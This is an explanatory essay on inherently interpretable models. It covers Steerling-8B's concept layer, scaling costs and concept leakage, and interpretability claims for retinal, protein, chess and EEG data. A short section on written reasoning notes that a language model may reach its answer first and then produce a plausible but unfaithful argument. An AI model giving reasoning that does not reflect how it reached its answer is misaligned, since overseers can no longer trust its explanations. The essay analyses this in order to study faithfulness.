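The labels apply to whole passages, so training has to work out which tokens express each concept. It combines the scores of the individual tokens with the formula

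probability that the concept is in the passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where each k is the concept's activation at one token, a number between 0 and 1. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 93%. One strong activation is enough, and training penalises the model if the result disagrees with the label.

The transformer's output for each token then splits into three parts, which Guide Labs calls channels:

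- The known channel contains the labelled concepts. The final model uses at most 32 of them for each prediction.
- The unknown channel contains about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, to represent what the known ones miss. At most 128 contribute to each prediction.
- The residual is whatever the other two leave out.

Each concept and each word in the vocabulary has its own vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's weight for that word, and this weight times the concept's activation is the concept's contribution to the word's score. The contributions add up exactly to the score because the last layer is linear.

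Here is an invented example for a sentence about someone's savings:

| Part of the model | Activation | Pull on "shares" | Contribution to "shares" | Pull on "sheep" | Contribution to "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept: investing | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Known concept: risk | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Residual | | | 0.4 | | 0.1 |
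| Total score | | | 4.8 | | 0 |

If these were the only two words, "shares" would have a probability of 99%. Setting the investing concept to zero would change the scores to 2.1 and 0.9 and lower the probability to 77%. People can calculate this effect from the table without rerunning the model.

The residual and the two concept channels always add up to the transformer's output, because the residual is defined as that output minus the two channels. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were random vectors. Guide Labs acknowledges that a large residual would leave it "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The explanation is useful only if the concepts contribute most of the score and their names are accurate.

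### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction with the formula

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is one channel's total contribution to the word's score, without its sign. In the example, the share for "shares" is (3.2 + 1.2) / 4.8, or 92%. On text that Steerling-8B had not seen, the company reports an average of 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

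The 87.6% combines the known and unknown channels. The unknown concepts have no names when training ends, so people have to guess what each one means from the words it makes more likely or the passages that activate it, as they would with an ordinary network. If the unknown channel accounted for most of the 87.6%, only a small part of each prediction would pass through concepts that people had named beforehand.

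Ignoring the signs can also make the concepts seem more important than they are. If the known channel adds 5 to a word's score, the unknown channel subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, although their contributions cancel and the final score is just the residual's 1.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design with no residual. Every prediction had to pass through a concept, so the share was 100% by definition. The company later compared the two designs in smaller models and kept the residual because removing it reduced the model's ability too much, so the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability reappeared inside the concept layer.

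Guide Labs reports that dropping the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two findings can both be true, because a residual may help a model learn during training, and multiple-choice benchmarks may not need the information it carries. But a small effect on benchmark scores does not rule out that the residual matters for some of the words the model writes.

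### What the concepts cost in ability

The best evidence on the concept layer's drawbacks comes from pairs of models that differ only in whether they have it. Guide Labs trained such pairs for ordinary models, which predict the next token, and for diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and can fill in several at once.

The company concludes that the concept layer adds a small, fixed amount to the loss, whatever the model's size. Its fitted curves are slightly more favorable to the concept models, because their loss falls faster as computing increases. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them in the ordinary design, and by about 11% and 15% in the diffusion design.

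Guide Labs points out that the concept layer has a fixed number of concepts, so it makes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest concept models at an unusual disadvantage, which makes progress at larger sizes look faster. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the concept models would eventually overtake the others.

The runs also span a narrower range of computing than the three orders of magnitude given in the company's summary. In its fitted curves, the amount of computing varies by a factor of about 17 for the models without concepts and 31 for those with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these runs, but it has no matching model without concepts. The comparison therefore gives good reason to think that the disadvantage of using concepts stays small in modest models, but weaker reason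 to think so at eight billion parameters.

The small runs predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, with a forecast of 2.61 and a slightly worse result of 2.72. The concepts' share was also below its forecast, at 87.6% instead of 91.9%, but the known and unknown channels overlapped less than expected. Guide Labs says interpretability improves with scale. Its measurements support this for the small models, but the overlap between the channels rose sharply in the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run. A shorter second stage of training brought it down again.

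Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of them on average, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The GSM8K benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems, has a large effect on the comparison, so the last column below leaves it out.

| Model | Training computing, relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
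|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on the full average but falls behind both when GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, is excluded. Its second stage of training included extra mathematics, so its lead is weak evidence about the concept layer's effect. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scores ten points higher with about twice the compute. The six models also differ in their training data, so it is impossible to tell how much of any gap comes from the concept layer.

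The company produced all these figures itself, and it sells interpretability as its main advantage. It has released the base model's weights, so other researchers can check how Steerling-8B behaves. But checking the claim about a fixed penalty would require training new pairs of models, preferably with at least one pair as large as Steerling-8B.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

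*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of changes that people might make to the model. Training must produce a model that meets five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the things the explanation refers to, such as concept activations, are part of the calculation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output will change if someone changes one of them, to within a stated tolerance.
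3. Validity: training prepared the model for changes of that kind.
4. Interpretation: the descriptions that people read match what the parts of the model represent.
5. Coverage: the explained parts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern whether the explanation matches the calculation, and the other two concern whether people can understand enough of it. A saliency map from an ordinary network can fail the third condition. Deleting a word to see what changes may produce an input unlike anything in training, so the result may show only how the network handles strange inputs. Steerling-8B was trained on text with many hidden tokens, so hiding a word is a fairer test.

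To highlight important words, however, the company gradually changes a word's vector from the "hidden" vector to the real one and adds up the effects along the way, rather than using that simple test. Training covered both ends of this path but not the blends between them, so the third condition holds less clearly than the company suggests.

Whether the sum correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept's activation also depends on the layer. For a change in the last layer, the sum gives the immediate effect on every word's score exactly. But people usually steer Steerling-8B by adding the concept's vector to earlier layers as well, and the sum can't predict the effect of those additions, which pass through the rest of the transformer.

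The company acknowledges that the definition is narrower than full interpretability: "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". About 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters lie outside the concept layer. People can see that the investing concept raised the score of "shares", but the layers that activated that concept remain opaque, like the feature extractors in image models.

The model can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but a passage could be very similar and have had no effect on the model. In February 2026, Guide Labs described this feature as tracing an output to the training data that drove it. In its June report, Guide Labs claimed only similarity and stated that the feature does not measure influence.

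### Whether the labels describe what drives the output

The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because concept leakage can occur in these models as it does in image models. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum would correctly predict the effect of changing this concept, but the name would mislead readers.

The company tries to prevent leakage by replacing the model's own activations with the correct labels for part of training. This stops the model from using those activations to carry extra information. But correct labels are not available when people use the model, so training gradually withdraws them until the model relies entirely on its own activations. Training then favors activations that carry extra useful information again.

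Guide Labs offers several kinds of evidence that the names are accurate. Human annotators generally recognised the concepts in its study, but this tests the list of names rather than how the model uses them. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matches the words the concept makes more likely, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5. This tests a concept's effect on the output, but not when the concept becomes active.

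The company also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. Many of the 33,000 concepts must be rare, and when a concept is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. For example, a model might flag 90% of the passages that contain a concept and 1% of those that don't, which would give an AUC of 94.5%. If the concept appeared in 1 of every 10,000 passages, fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged passages would contain it.

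Steering shows that the concepts can affect the output. Guide Labs tested 72 concepts after the main training run and had a language model score how strongly each appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average was 0.03 without steering and 1.07 with it, though steering made the writing less fluent. About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strong the steering. The average with steering rose to 1.25 after a second stage of training, which included practice in responding to steering. In a comparison of shorter runs, that practice raised the average only from 1.21 to 1.24 and mainly made the text more fluent. These results make it unlikely that the concept vectors are meaningless, but a vector that steers text towards sport can still carry information about gender.

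A stronger test would adapt the random-word experiment that De Santis and colleagues described for image models. Researchers would train a second language model with the concept labels shuffled among passages, then compare its loss and the share carried by its concepts with those of the first model. If both were nearly as good, the original figures would be little evidence that the concept names matter.

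Even accurate concept names can fail to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In one of the company's examples, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling-8B advises diversifying. The largest concept contributions come from "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and smaller ones include "Second-Person Address". An answer that recommended buying the stock would probably involve the same concepts, so they identify the subject of the answer but don't explain why the model advised against the purchase.

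### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may seem to solve this problem. The text can give the reason for a recommendation in full sentences, without a concept layer. Unlike an explanation that a separate method produces afterwards, it can also affect the answer, because the model reads its earlier words as it writes later ones.

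Readable reasoning is not enough to make a language model inherently interpretable. The same opaque network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the reasons given. The network may compute the answer early and then generate a plausible argument for it. Guide Labs says written reasoning fails the second condition, because people can't reliably predict from the text how the answer would change if a reason changed.

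In such a test, a model might calculate 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then answer 408. A researcher changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it answers 418, it used the written step. If it still answers 408, it either corrected the mistake or calculated the product another way, and the original text did not fully describe how it reached the answer.

Designers could make the final step depend on the text by having an ordinary calculator add up the numbers the model writes. People could then fully verify that step, as they can with the last layer of a concept bottleneck. They still could not tell from the text how the network chose those numbers, and a calculator cannot complete the answer to most questions that people ask a language model.

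## Data for which only black-box methods are thought to work

When people say that only a black box works for a certain kind of data, such as retinal photographs, protein sequences or chess positions, they may mean any of three things:

- The "not yet" claim: nobody has built an accurate readable model so far.
- The vocabulary claim: people cannot state an accurate model in the concepts they now have.
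- The complexity claim: no short description of the task exists, in any concepts.

These claims need different evidence. The "not yet" claim needs a record of serious attempts that compare readable models and black boxes on the same data. A single success refutes it, so it can stop being true at any time.

To test the vocabulary claim, researchers could measure every property that specialists can name and train the best black box they can on those measurements alone. If it did as well as a black box trained on the raw data, the named properties would contain enough information, and the difficulty would be combining them in a readable way. If it did much worse, the list would be missing something, though specialists might have a word for it and have overlooked it.

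Establishing that some data are too complex to describe both briefly and accurately requires a proof that every short description gets many cases wrong. Failed searches are not enough, however many there are, because an accurate short description could still be found, and it would refute the claim.

### Retinal photographs

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which specialists had known no way to do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, report that the network was trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs and had an AUC of 0.97. Sex is a convenient test case because medical collections almost always record it, though doctors don't need a network to identify it.

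In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. Other networks have come close, at least on photographs like those they were trained on. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) cites one with an AUC of 0.96. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes another with an AUC of 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a different clinic. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed group of patients in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021).

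The main readable attempt is a linear model that Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) describe in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*. Six of its 42 measurements of each photograph describe shape, such as the angles of the main blood vessels and the ovalness of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The other 36 are colour values from nine places. On average, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener colour around the disc.

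Yamashita and colleagues compare an "accuracy" of 80.4% for this model with 97% for networks, but both figures appear to be AUCs. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an earlier result from the same method as an AUC. The model's scores also suggest that the 80.4% is an AUC. They average 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.81, while the accuracy is only about 74%.

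The gap between 0.80 and 0.97 is large, but so is the difference in the amount of data:

| Model | Training photographs | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin's network | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network trained on UK Biobank | 84,743 | 0.93 |
| Network for healthy eyes, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Network for eyes with diabetic damage, 2025 | 2,071 | 0.75 |
| Linear model with 42 measurements | 1,653 | 0.80 |

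With a few thousand photographs, networks did no better than the linear model. The comparison somewhat favors the linear model, because its photographs all came from one Japanese island and the team left out 555 normal eyes (of 2,208) that it could not measure. A million more photographs would also improve a network a great deal but add little to a model with only 42 weights.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out which features such networks use. They trained a network and used saliency maps and similar tools to come up with 14 possible differences between male and female retinas. Nine of the 14 appeared in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in another 400. In male eyes, the network of blood vessels was longer, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quadrant of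 the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The saliency maps did not have to be faithful for this to work, because the researchers used them only to get ideas, which they then tested separately. The team also taught the five signs to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. The ophthalmologists had done no better than chance before the session, and their performance improved significantly after it.

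The signs are weak, however. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports differences of 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. Someone who used only the strongest sign would be right about 56% of the time. Even if all five signs were independent, they would give an AUC of about 0.65. Reaching an AUC of 0.97 would take roughly 80 independent signs as strong as the best one. The large networks may therefore combine many slight differences, each of which people could name, rather than detect one obvious sign everyone has missed.

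Some of the named signs may also be wrong. *The German National Cohort*, a study of about 28,000 photographs, found slightly denser vessels in women, while Delavari and colleagues had found longer and more branched vessels in men. Density and length are different measurements, but one would expect the sex with longer vessels to have denser ones too.

So far, the "not yet" claim holds for the highest accuracy, while the vocabulary claim is undecided. Training a black box on Yamashita's 42 measurements would help decide it. An AUC near 0.97 would mean that the measurements are sufficient but a linear model combines them badly, whereas one near 0.80 would mean that the photographs contain something the measurements miss.

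Retinal images don't always require a black-box model. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes a prototype network that detects drusen in cross-sectional scans of the retina. Drusen are fatty deposits that doctors already recognise. The network uses five prototypes per class and compares patches only 33 pixels wide. Its developers report that the changes they made for interpretability did not substantially reduce its performance.

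### Protein sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction models, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, work out the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Protein language models, such as ESM-2, instead learn to fill in hidden amino acids, much as text models fill in words. Researchers then use the language models' internal representations for other tasks, such as looking for drug targets.

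An article in IBM's magazine, IBM Think, calls AlphaFold impressively accurate but says it gives little insight into how it reaches its predictions. Michal Rosen-Zvi of IBM Research says in the article that models designed for interpretability are often less powerful than opaque ones. She doesn't quantify this gap for proteins, and doing so is hard because most of the recent work explains existing networks instead of building interpretable ones to compare with them.

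The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which De Santis and colleagues also used to find concepts for image models. *PairSAE* (2026) gives a common form:

h = σ(Ex + b₁), x̂ = Dh + b₂

Here x is the list of numbers that the protein model computes, h is a much longer list in which most entries are zero, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from h. The function σ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b₁ and b₂ to make x̂ close to x while keeping h sparse. Researchers call the entries of h features.

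*InterPLM* (2024) applied this method to a small version of ESM-2 and expanded the 320 neurons in each of its six layers to 10,420 features. Far more features than neurons matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Changing one feature's value also changed the model's predictions for other amino acids in the chain, which is some evidence that the model uses these features.

Researchers often use the F1 score to decide whether a feature matches a concept. The score is high only if the feature is active in most cases of the concept and few other cases. Suppose 100 proteins have a certain binding site, and a feature is active in 80 proteins, 60 of which have the site. Then 75% of the proteins in which the feature is active have the site, and the feature is active in 60% of the proteins that have it, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or 0.67. *ProtSAE* (2025) also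 uses the biological labels to train the autoencoder, so that features match known concepts from the start. *PairSAE* extends the method to networks that predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules that bind to it.

This research provides little evidence for or against the vocabulary claim, because comparing features with existing labels can only identify concepts that biologists already have. A feature that matches no label could be meaningless, or it could represent a property that nobody has named or a known property missing from the database. *InterPLM* uses some of its features to suggest missing labels. A more direct test would keep only the features with reliable names, in effect creating a concept bottleneck for proteins, and measure how much of the model's accuracy remains.

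The complexity claim is doubtful for structure prediction. The physical laws that govern how a chain folds can be stated briefly. A program that simulated every atom could in principle predict many structures, but it would be too slow to use, and no one could understand a fold by reading its billions of steps.

How much a readable model would help also depends on what people do with the predictions. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary if people can check the output. Laboratories can check a predicted structure, but checks cost money. According to IBM Think, drug companies hesitate to spend millions on a molecule without knowing why a model chose it.

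### Board games

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to score each position and suggest moves, and a search to explore how play might continue.

Chess programs with readable rules could already beat any human player before AlphaZero, a black box, was built. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with scoring rules that people had largely designed by hand, which gave points for each piece and for features such as a safe king. AlphaZero did have an advantage over such rules, since it later beat Stockfish, then a leading program with hand-written rules.

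These older programs were only partly readable. Anyone could read a rule that gives nine points for a queen, but the programs examined millions of positions before choosing a move. In Lipton's terms, they were decomposable but not simulatable.

Chess also shows why the complexity claim needs care, because a program short enough to fit on a page would play it perfectly. The program follows every possible game to its end, marks each ending as a win, draw or loss, and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best move available. No computer could ever finish running it, since chess has far too many positions, but it describes perfect play completely and exactly.

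*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters through puzzles. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour tempted the opponent to advance the pawn, which left a lasting weakness.

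The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before training on this concept, and in two of four others afterwards. This is encouraging, but it is very little data. If the training had no effect and the player could solve exactly two of the eight puzzles, both would be in the second set 21% of the time by chance.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained it in ordinary chess terms, such as the pawn giving White something to attack later. People could therefore state the plan in existing concepts, even though a very strong player had not thought of it. Learning many such plans would still not give a player an interpretable version of AlphaZero, because the study explains selected ideas and not how the network weighs them in every position.

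### Brain and heart recordings

Several groups have built interpretable prototype networks for EEG and heart recordings. A single point in these recordings, like a single pixel in an image, means little on its own. If the type of data alone made black-box methods necessary, they should be necessary for these recordings too.

*ProtoEEGNet* (2023) is a model for detecting brief discharges that occur between seizures and are a sign of epilepsy. Its data are 16,646 one-second EEG recordings, and eight specialists voted on whether each contained a discharge. The model works like ProtoPNet, with 108 stored recordings as prototypes, 12 for each of nine classes. But it compares whole recordings instead of patches, so a doctor sees one complete second of EEG next to another.

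*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) describes a successor that predicts from the most similar stored recordings and takes the specialists' disagreements into account. In a simple version of this idea, if the three closest recordings had 8, 7 and 6 votes out of eight, the model would predict a discharge with a probability of 21/24, or 88%. The successor also adds statistics that people can interpret to its measure of similarity, along with weights that show which electrodes mattered. This addresses part of the problem with ProtoPNet, where two patches could match for reasons nobody could see.

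The developers claim state-of-the-art accuracy, which would mean no gap on this task. Other researchers still need to confirm that. The network that encodes the recordings remains opaque, as in the image models.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) trained a prototype network on 50,697 events from 2,711 hospital patients. The network sorts events into seizures, four rhythmic or repeating patterns, and everything else. The recordings were labelled by 124 raters, and the network can use a recording as a prototype only if at least 20 raters voted on it. This rule leaves 10,641 candidates and makes the network less likely to show doctors a badly labelled example as an explanation.

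The evidence is thinner for heart recordings. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) trained a prototype model on single heartbeats. One prototype showed a long flat line where a beat was missing, and two cardiologists confirmed that the prototypes were meaningful. Their review checked the explanations, not the model's accuracy. Later work includes ProtoECGNet (2025), which can assign several diagnoses to one recording, and *ProtoSSL* (2026), which studies how to pretrain prototype models without labels.

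Specialists labelled the EEG recordings by looking at them, so whatever determines the label must be something they can see, even if they can't fully put it into words. The vocabulary claim could therefore hardly be true of the EEG tasks. By contrast, a person's sex in the retinal task, a protein's shape and the winner of a chess game don't depend on anyone's reading of the data, so a network can find patterns that no specialist has noticed.

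This also explains why prototype models had less trouble with drusen than with sex in images of the eye. It suggests that they would have more trouble predicting something from an EEG that neurologists can't see in it, such as who will develop dementia in ten years. The stored examples might match well without anyone being able to see what they had in common.

Labels from specialists also hide any advantage a black box might have. If the specialists' vote counts as the right answer, a network that detects something they all missed is marked wrong.

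### What algorithmic information theory proves

*The Limits of AI Explainability* is the most direct attempt to put the complexity claim on a mathematical footing. It measures the complexity of a model f by K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. This is called Kolmogorov complexity. The central theorem is that if an explanation g is simpler than f by more than a fixed constant c,

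K(g) < K(f) − c

then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f is more complex than g, but g matches f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so f cannot be more complex than g.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which may not matter. Suppose a model matches a one-line rule on all but 1,000 arbitrary inputs out of a million. A program that reproduces the model exactly must also encode which inputs are the exceptions, which takes about 11,400 bits. The one-line rule omits that list and still agrees with the model on 99.9% of inputs.

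A stronger result concerns functions chosen at random. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, and so about 2^1,000,000 ways to assign each one a yes or no. Fewer than 2^1,001 programs are at most 1,000 bits long, so almost none of these functions has a short description. The paper also claims that every simpler explanation of a random function is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of inputs, even if it is nearly as long as the full list of answers. This claim is too strong, because a program that stores three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The paper's argument holds for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length, which in this example is about 189,000 bits, already far too long for anyone to read as a rule.

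Neither theorem shows that a particular data set needs a black box. If a network predicts well on unseen cases, the task is not a random function, because a random function's values on some inputs can't be used to predict its values on others. The success of black boxes on retinas and proteins is therefore evidence that these tasks have some structure, though that structure may take a long time to describe.

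The central theorem also applies only to imitations of a given model, such as Poplin's network, and that model may contain much detail that does not improve its accuracy.

Researchers also cannot settle the matter by calculating the complexity, K, because no program can compute K for every function. A function can look complicated and still have a short program. The digits of π, for example, pass many tests for randomness, yet a few lines of code can produce any number of them. Failing to find a short program for a task therefore does not show that the task is complicated, although finding one would show that it is simple.

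A final difficulty is that a program's length doesn't determine how readable it is. *The Limits of AI Explainability* treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but this measure doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A perfect chess program can be short, yet a player who reads it learns almost nothing about which move to make. No short program could generate a telephone directory, but anyone can look up a number in one.

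The paper also argues that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error at the same time. This argument has the same limits as the theorems behind it. "Error" here means disagreement between an explanation and the model it explains, so the result is a problem for rules that require simple and exact explanations of black boxes. A rule that required an interpretable model would avoid this problem, because such a model needs no separate explanation.

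### Human concepts or research effort

One reading of these cases is that black boxes perform better on raw data because the useful patterns go beyond human concepts. Ophthalmologists had looked at retinas for more than a century without noticing a difference between the sexes, and AlphaZero found plans that grandmasters missed. On this reading, a model restricted to concepts that experts could name beforehand would have missed these patterns too.

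Rudin and colleagues take the other view. They accept that neural networks "currently" have an advantage on raw data, but maintain that interpretable networks can match black-box ones. They suggest that researchers might neglect interpretable models because training one can be a harder mathematical problem, people may need several attempts to define "interpretable" for a new kind of data, and an interpretable model tends to expose faults in the data that someone then has to fix. The retinal figures fit this account, since the black box had about a thousand times as many photographs as the linear model.

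Each explanation fits some cases better. Research effort better explains the results for EEG, where prototype models improved once researchers worked on them. In chess and in studies of the retina, black-box models found things that experts had not, but people could then learn some of them. This is evidence against models limited to concepts experts already had, but not against interpretable models in general.

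The two readings also imply different future results. If the problem is a lack of effort, readable models should keep improving as researchers add measurements and data, and the retinal AUC should rise from 0.80 towards 0.97. If the problem is human concepts, the AUC should level off well before that, however many named measurements the model uses. The published figures can't yet distinguish between the two, because Yamashita's method went from 0.78 to 0.80, but the first figure is for people in their twenties and the second for people over 40.

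## Whether people can follow interpretable models

Papers on interpretable models usually report a model's accuracy and sometimes its size, but fewer test whether people understand it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) complain in *HIVE* that researchers often use a few example explanations to argue that an image model is interpretable.

A model's form shows only that people could read it in principle. One term of a linear model is easy to read, but at five seconds per term, the hospital readmission model with over 4,000 terms would take more than five hours, and a reader would probably forget the first terms by the end. Large trees have the same problem. Kim and colleagues studied ProtoTree, an image classifier built as a decision tree with 511 tests. Each test checks a picture for a part like one in a stored picture. A prediction uses at most ten tests, but people in pilot studies still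 found the tree overwhelming. In the main study, the researchers therefore showed people the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two.

### What researchers count instead

Counting a model's parts is easier than testing whether people can follow it, so researchers count the terms in a linear model or the leaves and depth of a tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses such counts as a proxy for interpretability but warns that they do not allow an objective comparison between different kinds of model. A linear model with ten terms and a tree with ten leaves have the same count, but one may be much harder to follow.

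A single measure of size can also mislead when comparing models of the same kind. A decision tree with 16 leaves might need four tests for every prediction, or as many as 15 for some. Lipton therefore distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make one prediction. An official who has to approve the whole model needs a small tree, but a defendant checking one decision needs only a short path.

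The number of leaves or terms also doesn't show how a model is written. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 people. Longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied, and so did repeating variables and adding "cognitive chunks", which are new ideas that a reader has to keep in mind.

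Some researchers now replace human readers with a language model, which receives an explanation and tries to predict what the explained model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation, so a good score need not mean that the explanation helped. Studies with people can be inexpensive, though designing the tasks takes effort. One of Kim and colleagues' studies cost $70 for 50 participants.

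Many people who build interpretable models may not see a need for such tests. *Position* (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only interpretable models. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, some answered that the model was inherently interpretable. That is a reasonable answer about faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether anyone understood the model.

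### Predicting apartment prices

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People saw eight features of each apartment, such as the distance to the subway, and the model used either all eight or only two (bathrooms and floor area). Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

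The first experiment, with 1,250 people, separated three abilities:

- **Predicting the model's output.** People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups did.
- **Following the model when it was useful.** On ordinary apartments, the same people stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On average, participants would have done better by simply copying the model.
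- **Noticing its mistakes.** One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who did not.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights was no longer a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in a fourth experiment that skipped this step, except among people who also saw a message that the apartment was unusual.

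Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation, and a warning is a simple remedy if the software can recognise unusual cases. Too much detail also seemed to make people's predictions worse for ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting both the model's output and the actual prices.

These results are more about how a model is displayed than which model is chosen. The "black box" was the same linear model with its weights hidden, so the experiments do not show that a complex model would have served people better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also cover only one task and people without special training.

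### Judging birds by prototypes

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on photographs of birds. They compared GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind a black box's prediction, with three interpretable models. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a picture with stored parts, while BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

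In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Right species picked from four |
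|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. The post-hoc method did best in the four-way task, but its success rate fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing, on photographs that the black box had misclassified. The researchers did not run the four-way task with misclassified photographs for the prototype models.

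Participants were also too confident. They rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task but at 3.5 after seeing their results, and several said they had expected to do better. They still valued the explanations. They wanted a model with 6.2% higher accuracy for identifying birds, and 10.9% higher accuracy for driving a car, before they would give them up.

A likely reason for the poor results is that prototype models score similarity differently from how people judge it. People's ratings of how alike two parts looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

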